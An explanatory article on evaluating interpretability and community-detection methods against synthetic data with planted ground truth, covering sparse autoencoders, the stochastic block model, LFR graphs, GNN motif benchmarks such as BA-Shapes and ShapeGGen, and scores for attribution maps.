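# Testing interpretability methods on synthetic data with known ground truth

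## Why test an interpretability method on made-up data?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. Its methods yield specific claims, such as that certain pixels decided a classification, that a layer represents whether the text is in French, or that a few components do the arithmetic. In a real network, nobody knows the right answers to check these claims against. Engineers choose the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, often billions of them, without any record of what they do. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, wrote that methods for explaining image classifiers are hard to judge because nobody knows which parts of the input matter to the model.

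One way around the obstacle is to build a generator, a program that samples data from a known process with adjustable settings, and deliberately plant some structure in its output. This planted structure is the ground truth, or known correct answer. The researcher then runs the method as they would on any other network or dataset and scores it by how much of the planted structure it finds.

### Attribution methods

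An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a pixel, a word, a table column or a graph node, for its influence on a prediction. Many of these methods work by intervention, which Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, write as a difference. If f(x) is the model's output for input x, and x∖S is the same input with part S removed or altered, then S receives the score f(x) − f(x∖S). For example, if a classifier rates a picture 0.9 for "bird", and 0.3 with the wing blanked out, the wing scores 0.6. Other methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

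*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that attribution shows which regions of the input influenced a prediction, but not how the network represents and processes them. It also notes that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

### Features, directions and superposition

Other methods analyze the inside of the network. For each input, a layer produces an activation, a vector of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. A feature is a property that the network represents in that space, such as "this text is in French". Many neurons (individual entries of the vector) respond to several unrelated properties, so not every feature has a neuron to itself.

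Much current work therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, spelled out. On this hypothesis each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and features add up. If features 1, 2 and 3 have directions w₁, w₂, w₃ and are present with strengths f₁, f₂, f₃, the activation is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃.

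Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. One possible counterexample is that some language models appear to represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures.

A space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, by directions that overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Put three features into a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

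w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). We can read the features back by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference from feature 1 in the readings of the other features. A ReLU, a common network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this interference and gives the correct readings, 2, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are read at half their true strength. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and no method could tell this activation from that of an input with no features.

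Superposition works well as long as few features are present at once. It is also more useful in larger spaces, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on made-up sparse features and found that the networks used superposition. When each of five features was absent 90% of the time, a network with two dimensions represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

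The simplest tool for reading features is a probe, a classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a known variable from activations. The researcher must choose the variable beforehand. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it. A failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues analyze two independent binary features that lie in opposite directions along a single line. In this case, the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either feature, while a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as the features become rare.

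### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features that nobody has named in advance. It is a small separate model, which researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. The units go by the name of latents. An encoder turns an activation h into latent values z, and a decoder turns these back into an approximate activation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

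ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of the matrix W_dec is a direction in activation space, one per latent, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent values, weighted by a constant λ, and it pushes most latents to zero. Designers want a low L0, the average number of latents active on one input, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the basic recipe penalises the sum instead. The recipe also fixes the length of every decoder column at one. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity by shrinking all the latent values and lengthening the columns to compensate.

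Researchers hope the decoder columns will line up with the directions the network uses, but the loss doesn't measure whether they do.

### Circuit discovery

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, describes the usual procedure, in which researchers locate the circuit by intervening on the network and then judge whether it is faithful. A circuit is faithful if the behaviour survives when the researcher replaces the output of everything outside it with zeros, average values or values recorded on another input. Published circuits vary a good deal in size. Of the circuits re-examined in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the one a language model uses to complete a year so that it comes after a given starting year has 235 connections, and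 the one a model uses to pick the right person's name to finish a sentence has 963.

### Why substitutes for an answer key fall short

When researchers have no ground truth, they use scores that don't require it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 metrics for explanations, and several studies that tested such metrics and found many of them unreliable. They attribute the unreliability largely to the lack of any external reference.

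Plausibility to a human reader is a tempting but unreliable substitute for ground truth. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *AttributionLab*, an attribution can look sensible even when the network uses other parts of the input, and a correct one can look odd. People and networks may solve the same task in different ways, so checking for agreement with human reasoning partly tests the network, not just the attribution method.

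Experiments show directly that plausible results are easy to produce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis still picked out spots in the brain that predicted emotional situations. The paper collects similar results for neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Attribution maps can still look convincing after a network's weights are scrambled, and a simple probe could partly distinguish favourable from unfavourable film reviews using the activations of an untrained language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained language models and in many settings got interpretability and reconstruction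 scores similar to those they got with trained models.

A random network still passes on information from its input, so a probe can correctly detect information about sentiment in it. But this doesn't show that the network has learned to compute sentiment.

Reconstruction error has a different weakness: it can be zero even when the SAE's description of the activation is wrong. In the example with three directions in the plane, suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together, each at strength 1. The activation is then (0.5, 0.87), which has length one. An SAE with a latent in that direction can reconstruct the activation perfectly using only that latent at strength 1, while the true description needs two. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the wrong one has half the sparsity penalty, so its loss is lower on such inputs.

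In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 feature directions, most of them rare, and trained four SAE designs on the resulting activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted directions, while the best recovered 43%. Judged by explained variance alone, the four designs would have looked equally good.

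Faithfulness, the usual score for circuits, is better grounded because it is measured by intervening on the model, but the intervention also changes the inputs to the components that are kept. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits that four discovery methods had found in pretrained language models. Depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs. The test on new prompts is also a behavioural score, measured under one fixed kind of intervention, so it does not identify the true mechanism. They therefore repeated part of the work on models with known mechanisms, where a worse circuit sometimes still had a higher faithfulness score than the correct one.

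### Where a designer can plant the answer

The designer can build the ground truth into the input data by choosing what determines the label, then leave the network to learn the task. Yang pasted objects into photographs of scenes and gave each picture both an object label and a scene label, so that the same pixels matter much more for one task than for the other. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified existing datasets so that the correct attribution follows from the modification. With graphs, a generator can insert a motif, a small subgraph such as a five-node house shape, whose presence determines the label.

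The designer of a synthetic dataset chooses the ground truth of the data, meaning which inputs or hidden variables (quantities that shape the data but that the network never sees) determine the label. This does not fix the ground truth of the model, meaning which inputs or internal parts the trained network relies on, which may not be the ones the designer intended.

A generator might draw squares and circles and label each picture by its shape. The whole outline makes a figure a square, but a network can label every picture correctly by looking only for corners. An attribution map that marks only the corners would then describe the model accurately but not the data. Zhang and colleagues showed that such a mismatch can occur by training a network that reached 100% accuracy while ignoring part of the planted evidence.

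*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argued, with examples from credit scoring and biology, that whether a method should match the model or the data depends on its purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan needs to know what the model did, while a biologist usually wants to know what matters in the cell. Most tests of interpretability methods are meant to check explanations against the model, so a low score against the data is ambiguous: the explanation may be poor, or the model may have learned something other than what the designer planted. Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. Testers therefore also need to check whether the trained network relies on the planted evidence. A generator helps with this too, since it can redraw a bird without its wings and leave no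 hole in the picture.

**Artificial activations** are generated without a trained network. The generator fixes a set of feature directions, randomly selects which features are active in each sample and how strongly, and adds them up using the formula for h above. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with more than 16,000 features. Researchers know every feature's direction and when it was active, so they can compare an SAE's decoder columns and latent values with the true ones, without wondering whether a trained network caused any mismatch.

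We don't know how closely synthetic activations resemble those of a real language model. The designer builds the synthetic activations so that every feature is a direction, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. In a real model, it is unknown how often features occur, how they correlate, and whether all of them are directions. A method's recovery rate on synthetic data therefore applies to the generator that produced the data, and may not hold for a real model.

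A designer can also build the ground truth into a network by setting its weights by hand. Zhang and colleagues did this for an image network that counts the pixels of each colour and reports the most frequent colour. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and its designers know which pixels affect the output and in what direction, without assuming anything about what training did. However, hand-set weights may look nothing like trained ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore take failure on their network as showing that an attribution method does not work on networks in general, but they do not take success as showing that it does.

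InterpBench, a collection of small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), tries to reduce that drawback. It starts from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains that compiled weights have an unrealistic distribution. Each InterpBench network is therefore trained from scratch to follow the compiled circuit, with a penalty for any contribution from components outside it. The weights then come from training, and the circuit is still known by design. But training can fail to produce the intended circuit, so somebody has to verify that the network really uses it. Geng and colleagues checked ten of these models by replacing everything outside the intended circuit with values from other inputs. The circuits gave the same answer as the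 full network in 97.33 to 100% of cases.

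## How do graph generators plant a known structure?

Network scientists planted known structure in random graphs long before anyone tested explanations of neural networks this way. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and a node's degree is the number of edges it has. Many real graphs contain communities, such as circles of friends or web pages on one topic. A community is a group of nodes with many edges inside the group and few to the rest of the graph. Community detection means finding these groups from the edges alone. In a test of a detection method, the planted structure is the division of the nodes into groups.

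### The stochastic block model

The basic generator is the stochastic block model, which first appeared in the sociology literature, according to *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection* (2017). It assigns each of N nodes at random to one of q groups, then joins each pair of nodes with a probability that depends only on their groups. Each node's group is a hidden variable, since the method under test receives only the edges.

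In the simplest version, the planted partition, all q groups have the same expected size. Two nodes are linked with probability c_in/N if they are in the same group and c_out/N if they are in different groups. A node has on average c_in/q neighbours in its own group and c_out/q in each of the others. With two groups, the average degree is c = (c_in + c_out)/2.

If c_in and c_out are almost equal, the groups leave hardly any trace in the edges. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate where the trace becomes too weak. In a very large graph with two equal groups, a method can find the groups only if

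|c_in − c_out| > 2√c.

With an average degree of 5, the limit is 2√5, or about 4.47. The groups are detectable when c_in = 8 and c_out = 2, a difference of 6, but not when c_in = 6 and c_out = 4, a difference of 2. In the second graph, a node has on average three neighbours in its own group and two in the other, so 60% of all edges run inside groups. *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (2011) expresses the same limit as the share of edges that must run inside groups, which is about 72% for two groups and an average degree of 5.

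Dividing both sides of the condition by two makes it easier to interpret. The left side becomes the expected number of neighbours in a node's own group minus the expected number in the other group. The right side becomes √c, which is roughly how much a node's degree varies by chance in a sparse random graph. Detection is therefore possible when the planted difference is larger than this chance variation.

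Below the limit, Decelle and colleagues found essentially no difference between a graph with planted groups and a completely random graph of the same average degree. *Community detection in networks with unequal groups* (2015) says that the best available method then assigns nodes to groups no more accurately than flipping a q-sided coin. A planted answer may therefore be impossible for any method to find, even though the designer knows all of it, so a score of zero on such a graph is not evidence against the method. The three overlapping features that cancelled to (0, 0) in the previous section were a small example of this problem.

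For q equal groups, the limit becomes q√c. Decelle and colleagues also found that, with more than four groups, there is a narrow band just below the limit where the groups are detectable in principle, but probably not by any algorithm that runs in a reasonable time.

### The LFR benchmark

For years, the standard test for community detection was a planted partition of 128 nodes in four groups of 32, with an average degree of 16. Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi (2008), in *Benchmark graphs for testing community detection algorithms*, objected that it was small, with groups of equal size and nodes of roughly equal degree. In real networks, a few nodes have very many edges and most have few, and community sizes also vary widely. The old test had also become so easy that many algorithms did about equally well on it, which made it little use for comparing them.

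Their replacement, known as LFR from their initials, has settings for the number of nodes N, the average degree, and the exponents of two power laws, γ for degrees and β for community sizes. A further setting, the mixing parameter μ, is the share of a node's edges that lead out of its community. If μ is 0.3, a node with 20 edges has 14 inside its community and 6 outside. The generator works in five steps:

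1. It draws a degree for every node from the first power law and connects the nodes at random in keeping with these degrees.
2. It uses μ to work out how many of each node's edges should stay inside the node's community.
3. It draws community sizes from the second power law so that they add up to N. The smallest community must be larger than the smallest degree, and the largest community larger than the largest degree, so that every node fits somewhere.
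4. It puts each node into a randomly chosen community, provided the community is larger than the number of neighbours the node needs there. If the community is already full, the generator removes a random member, which then needs a new place. This continues until every node has one.
5. It rewires edges, without changing any node's degree, until the share of outside edges is close to μ.

The last step is only approximate, because a node with three edges can only have an outside share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) reports an extension of LFR to graphs with directed or weighted edges and overlapping communities.

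Lancichinetti and colleagues scored methods by normalized mutual information, which compares the planted partition A with the detected partition B. In its usual form it is

NMI = 2·I(A;B) / (H(A) + H(B)).

H is the entropy of a partition, the information needed to state which group a node is in, and I is the information that one partition gives about the other. Identical partitions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. Suppose the planted partition divides four nodes into two pairs. A method that puts all four into one group scores 0, because its answer carries no information. A method that leaves every node on its own scores 2/3, since H(A) is 1 bit, H(B) is 2 bits and I is 1 bit. In this example, splitting the planted groups lowers the score much less than merging them, although neither answer is useful.

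The new benchmark exposed a fault in modularity optimization, the most popular method of the time. This method searches for the partition with the highest modularity, a measure of how far the number of edges inside groups exceeds what chance would produce. On the old benchmark, it recovered the planted groups perfectly as long as each node had no more than about 6 of its 16 edges outside its group. On LFR graphs, it began to fail even when communities had few edges between them, because it merged small communities into larger ones. Lancichinetti and colleagues found that the planted partition had lower modularity than the wrong one the method had returned, so the fault was in the objective rather than the search. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder's loss can be lower for a wrong description of an activation than for the correct one.

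They also tested four pairs of exponents, three average degrees and a range of values of μ, and averaged the results over 100 graphs at each point. The results depended on every setting, and the method did worse on graphs of 5,000 nodes than on graphs of 1,000, so a score from one setting would have been a poor measure of its performance.

Designers need to keep the detectability limit in mind when they choose the hardest settings. By the definition in *Community detection algorithms* (2009), the groups in the old four-group benchmark remain well defined until 12 of a node's 16 edges go outside its group (μ = 3/4). But for four groups and an average degree of 16, the detectability limit q√c is 16, which corresponds to c_in = 28 and c_out = 12, or 7 edges inside the group and 9 outside. Between 9 and 12 outside edges, the groups exist by definition, but a method should not be expected to find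 them. The boundary is less sharp in a graph of only 128 nodes because the formula is exact only for very large graphs.

### What happened on real networks

Real networks have no planted groups, so researchers used metadata instead, which are recorded facts about the nodes, such as a person's club or a product's category. *Defining and Evaluating Network Communities based on Ground-truth* (2012) collected 230 large networks whose nodes had stated group memberships and treated these memberships as ground truth.

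Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, ran eleven detection methods on both kinds of graph. Their artificial graph was an LFR graph with 1,000 nodes, 40 communities and a μ of 0.5. For each known group, they took the detected community that matched it best and calculated the Jaccard score, which is the number of nodes in both groups divided by the number in either. The average over all known groups is the recall, and the same calculation starting from the detected communities gives the precision. Four of the methods scored 1.00 for both recall and precision on the LFR graph.

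The methods did worse on large real networks. Infomap, one of the four perfect methods, had a recall of 0.16 on a network of Flickr users and 0.14 on one of two networks from the blogging site LiveJournal, where the metadata groups were those that users had joined. For most of the large networks, even the best normalized mutual information between detected and metadata groups rarely exceeded 0.3. Scores were higher on a network of Amazon products, partly because its categories had many levels, some of which matched the detected groups.

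One possible explanation is that the methods failed to find the best partition by their own standards. Hric and colleagues tested this on a map of the internet whose metadata groups were countries. The partition by country had a modularity of 0.38, while a modularity method had found partitions above 0.50, so poor optimization does not explain why the method missed the countries. They left open whether researchers have the wrong idea of a community or whether the edges alone do not contain enough information to recover the metadata.

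Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, argued that metadata should not serve as ground truth. When detected communities do not match the metadata, the algorithm may have performed badly, the metadata may be unrelated to the edges or describe a different aspect of the network from the one the algorithm found, or the network may have no detectable communities. Most researchers assumed the algorithm was at fault.

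Their main example is a network of 34 members of a karate club, which split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers have long used the factions as the correct answer for this network. Under the stochastic block model, the most likely division into two groups separates a few well-connected leaders from their followers. Decelle and colleagues had found the same two divisions, and the one by degree (number of connections) was also more likely in their work. A modified block model that allows for differences in degree comes closer to the factions, so it looks like the better method. If the records had listed the club's four officers instead of the factions, the ordinary model might have looked better on the same network.

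Peel and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason. Let T be the true groups and g the process that turns them into a network, so the observed network is G = g(T). Different processes with different true groups can produce the same network, g₁(T₁) = g₂(T₂), in which case no algorithm can determine from G alone which groups were the true ones. They also proved that every method has the same accuracy when averaged over all possible community detection problems. A method can still be the best for one class of networks, such as networks of genes, but better performance on one generator need not carry over to another.

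Only synthetic networks have a known ground truth, but a method that scores perfectly on one can still score very low on real networks. The drop may come partly from the metadata and partly from the methods, and the low scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

### Houses, cycles and grids

Researchers who explain graph neural networks (GNNs) have borrowed the idea of planting structure in random graphs, and use it to test explanations of a network's predictions. In each layer of a GNN, every node collects messages from its neighbours and uses them to update its own vector, so after three layers the vector depends on nodes up to three steps away. Some GNNs classify single nodes and others classify whole graphs. An explainer is an attribution method for GNNs that scores edges, nodes or node features. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that marking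 the correct explanations in real graphs by hand is laborious and requires expert knowledge. Planting motifs makes hand-marking unnecessary, because researchers already know which parts of the graph they planted.

The best-known example is BA-Shapes, which *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced to test an explainer of the same name. The generator starts with a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes, which is grown one node at a time. Each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many edges, so a few nodes become hubs. The generator then attaches 80 house motifs to randomly chosen nodes. Each house is a square with a triangular roof and has five nodes and six edges. Finally, the generator adds 0.1N random edges as noise, where N is the number of nodes. The houses contribute 400 nodes, so N is 700 and there are about 70 noise edges.

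Each node gets one of four labels, depending on whether it is at the top, middle, or bottom of a house, or not in a house. The nodes carry no informative features, so a GNN can predict the labels only from the pattern of edges. For a node in a house, the ground truth is the set of edges in that house.

The same paper introduced three variants. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) added BA-2Motifs, in which each label applies to a whole graph.

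| Dataset | Base graph | Planted motifs | Nodes | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | Barabási–Albert, 300 nodes | 80 houses | 700 | 4, by position in the house |
| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs, with node features | 160 houses | 1,400 | 8, by position and community |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree | six-node cycles | 871 | 2, in a cycle or not |
| Tree-Grid | binary tree | 80 grids of 3 by 3 nodes | 1,231 | 2, in a grid or not |
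| BA-2Motifs | Barabási–Albert, 20 nodes | one house or one five-node cycle | 25 in each of 1,000 graphs | 2, by motif |

Published descriptions of these datasets do not always match the data. Ying and colleagues describe Tree-Cycles as a tree with 80 six-node cycles, but the dataset has 871 nodes in total. The tree accounts for 511 of them, as the size of Tree-Grid confirms (511 + 80 × 9 = 1,231), which leaves enough for only 60 cycles. Luo and colleagues give 800 graphs in their description of BA-2Motifs but 1,000 in their statistics. Neither discrepancy affects the principle, but anyone comparing scores across papers should check that the papers used the same graphs.

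BA-2Motifs is the simplest of the five. Half the graphs contain a house and half a five-node cycle. The base graphs come from the same random process in both classes, so only the motif distinguishes the classes. The graphs average about 25.5 edges. Removing the motif and the edge that attaches it leaves 19 edges for 20 nodes, so the base graph is a tree and every cycle belongs to the motif. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so that edge alone determines the label, although the answer key includes the whole motif.

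Both papers score an explainer as a classifier of edges. Edges inside the motif are positive, all others are negative, and the explainer's importance scores serve as predictions. Luo and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen other edge. An explainer that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking of the edges, so the explainer doesn't have to decide how many to include.

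On the synthetic graphs, however, Ying and colleagues helped their explainer by setting its maximum explanation size to the size of the planted motif. On real graphs, where the right size is unknown, they used 10.

The Spurious Motifs dataset, described in the 2023 survey, has 18,000 graphs. Each combines one of three bases (a tree, a ladder or a wheel) with one of three motifs (a cycle, a house or a crane). Because the designer controls both parts, they can pair a certain base with a certain motif more often than chance, which makes the base a misleading clue alongside the real one, the motif.

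The planted evidence can also be spread along paths instead of forming a compact shape. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses a dataset called Infection, a random directed graph of 1,000 nodes, 50 of which the generator marks as infected. Each node's label depends on its distance from an infected node. The correct explanation for an infected node is the node itself, while for a node with label 2 it is every directed path of up to two steps that leads to the node. An explainer that always returns a small cluster of edges could do well on graphs with planted house shapes but badly on Infection.

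### ShapeGGen and its settings

BA-Shapes is a single recipe with almost no adjustable settings. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a generator with twelve settings. They built it partly to avoid flaws in the older datasets, such as labels that several pieces of evidence could explain equally well.

ShapeGGen starts with the motifs and builds the rest of the graph around them. In the standard dataset, SG-Base, it makes 1,200 separate copies of the house motif. It then adds a random number of nodes to each copy, six on average, so the expected subgraph size is 11. Each added node gets one edge to a house node, and house nodes that already have many edges are more likely to receive it.

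Next, the generator joins the subgraphs. For each pair, it tries with probability 0.006 to add an edge between them, again favouring nodes of high degree. After adding an edge, it counts the motifs near each node. If any node has more motifs in its neighbourhood than the number of classes K allows, the generator removes the edge and tries another. Finally, it keeps the largest connected part of the graph, which in SG-Base has more than 10,000 nodes.

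The label of a node v follows from a count:

label(v) = (number of motifs with at least one node among the neighbours of v) − 1.

Every node has at least one motif in its neighbourhood, because the extra nodes all attach directly to a house. With K = 2, a node gets label 0 if it has one motif in its neighbourhood and label 1 if it has two. A GNN has to count motifs to solve this task, whereas in BA-Shapes it has to recognise a node's position within a motif.

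In SG-Base, each node also has 11 features, of which 4 are informative. To generate these four, the generator picks corners of a four-dimensional cube as centres for each class, then draws each node's values from a normal distribution around one of its class's centres. A larger cube moves the classes further apart and makes the task easier. Most of the other features are random noise, but one is a "protected" feature that stands in for an attribute such as gender. It starts as a copy of the node's label, and the generator then changes it with probability φ. With two classes and φ = 0.5, it has no correlation with the label.

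Another setting, η, controls homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other. The generator adjusts the uninformative features so that linked nodes with the same label become more alike if η is positive and less alike if it is negative.

The ground truth consists of three masks, lists of zeros and ones that state what belongs to the correct explanation. They cover the part of the graph within L steps of the node, where L is the number of layers in the GNN, since nothing further away can affect the prediction:

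- The node mask is 1 for every node that belongs to a motif.
- The edge mask is 1 for every edge whose two ends are both motif nodes or the classified node itself.
- The feature mask is 1 for every informative feature.

By these definitions, the node mask can include nodes that don't affect the label. Only motifs that touch a node's immediate neighbours count towards its label, but SG-Base has L = 3, so the mask also marks houses two or three steps away.

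Agarwal and colleagues score explanations with the Jaccard score instead of the AUC. If the correct explanation is a house of five nodes and an explainer selects five nodes, three of them correct, the score is 3/7, or about 0.43. Where a graph has several equally valid explanations, they compare the explainer's answer with each and keep the best score. Unlike the AUC, the Jaccard score requires a fixed selection, so they use each method's top 25% of nodes, edges or features. A method can therefore lose points because the motif is smaller or larger than that selection, even if its ranking is perfect.

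The main advantage of having so many settings is that a researcher can change one and hold the others fixed. Agarwal and colleagues supply several ready-made datasets of this kind:

| Dataset | Difference from SG-Base |
|---|---|
| SG-Heterophilic | η is −1 instead of 1 |
| SG-Unfair | φ is 0.75 instead of 0.5 |
| SG-MoreInform | 8 of 11 features are informative instead of 4 |
| SG-LessInform | 4 of 21 features are informative instead of 4 of 11 |
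| SG-SmallEx | triangles instead of houses, subgraphs of 12 nodes instead of 11, and classes slightly closer together |

If an explainer does worse on SG-Heterophilic than on SG-Base, the change in homophily is the likely reason. The effect of smaller explanations is harder to isolate with SG-SmallEx because it also changes two other settings.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the node degrees in SG-Base with those in two real datasets, one of clients of a German bank and one of credit card holders. All three have many nodes of low degree and a few of very high degree, unlike a graph in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. The older community benchmark lacked this property, as Lancichinetti and colleagues had pointed out. But degree is only one way a synthetic graph can resemble a real one, and in the real graphs, house-shaped subgraphs don't determine who repays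 a loan.

### The small datasets in current use

Researchers still use the small motif datasets, even though adjustable generators are now available. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the papers introducing all four explainers it examined had used BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, used both datasets, along with BA-2Motifs, to compare counterfactual explainers, which look for a small change to a graph that would change the prediction. Six of their eleven datasets were synthetic motif datasets, and the rest were molecules, sentences and citation networks. Lu, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, likewise tested their explainer on three synthetic benchmarks and two real ones.

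One reason for this persistence is that some measurements need a planted answer. Villia and colleagues report the share of an explainer's proposed edits that touch the motif, which they could calculate only for the synthetic graphs.

They also extended BA-2Motifs. BA-3Motifs adds a third class with a five-node clique, in which every node is linked to every other, and BA-4Motifs adds a fourth with a four-node clique. In another variant, they removed one edge from the motif in a third of the graphs and gave those graphs their own label to test how explainers handle incomplete motifs. The choice of edge matters, because a house that loses the edge under its roof becomes a five-node cycle, which is the motif of a different class.

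## How well do attribution methods find planted evidence?

An attribution method gives a number to every pixel, node or column, while a planted answer is usually a mask that only marks which of them belong to the evidence. Testers can score the match between the two in several ways, and the choice can change which method ranks first.

### Scoring a map against a mask

Three common scores compare the mask with a set of selected pixels, such as the ten with the highest attribution. Precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie inside the mask, and recall is the share of the mask that the selection covers. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard score, is the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask divided by the number in at least one of them.

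*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) defines mass accuracy as the sum of the attribution inside the mask divided by the sum over the whole image.

Suppose an image has 16 pixels and the planted evidence fills four of them. Map A gives 0.85 to one of the four, 0.05 to each of three pixels outside the mask, and zero to the rest. Map B gives 0.15 to each of the four and 0.10 to each of four pixels outside. If the tester selects the four highest pixels, the scores are:

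| Score | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.25 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 1 |
| IoU | 0.14 | 1 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Which map is better depends on which pixels the network used. If it relied on a single pixel, map A is nearly right, but if it relied on all four, map B is closer. This is why Arras and colleagues object to IoU. A network may recognise an object from one part of it, but a map must cover the whole object to get a perfect score.

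They also report rank accuracy, which is the precision when the number of selected pixels equals the size of the mask. Their objection to IoU applies to this score too. If the rank accuracy is r, the IoU of the same selection is r/(2 − r), so both scores rank maps of the same image in the same order. Mass accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a map whose only marked pixel is inside the mask scores 1 even if the network used the whole object.

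*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) adds a score that takes distance into account. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the attribution would have to move to match the mask. The score is 1 minus this distance divided by the largest distance between two pixels. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, the largest distance is about 89 pixels, so a map that is off by nine pixels everywhere still scores 0.90.

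Each of these scores needs to be compared with a chance level. A map of random values has, on average, a mass accuracy equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. This share is 0.25 in the 16-pixel example, so a score of 0.3 would be poor there, but the same score would be good for a mask that covers 2% of the image.

### Graphs

Agarwal and colleagues compared eight explainers using GraphXAI, their software library. One test used SG-Base, the ShapeGGen graph in which a node's label depends on how many house motifs are next to it, and two types of GNN, known as GIN and GCN. Others used real molecules whose label follows from a chemical rule, such as whether the molecule contains a benzene ring, or both fluoride and a carbonyl group. These are the Jaccard scores for nodes:

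| Explainer | SG-Base, GIN | SG-Base, GCN | Benzene ring | Fluoride and carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.383 | 0.371 | 0.008 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.188 | 0.291 | 0.005 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.190 | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.165 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.194 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.044 | 0.091 |
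| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| Random choice | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.108 | 0.087 |

SubgraphX, which searches through possible subgraphs and estimates how much each contributes to the prediction, did best on SG-Base and on benzene rings. It scored 0.324 on SG-Base, where the highest possible score was about 0.55 because about 46% of the nodes belong to houses and each method could select only 25% of the nodes. On the fluoride and carbonyl task, SubgraphX did far worse than random choice.

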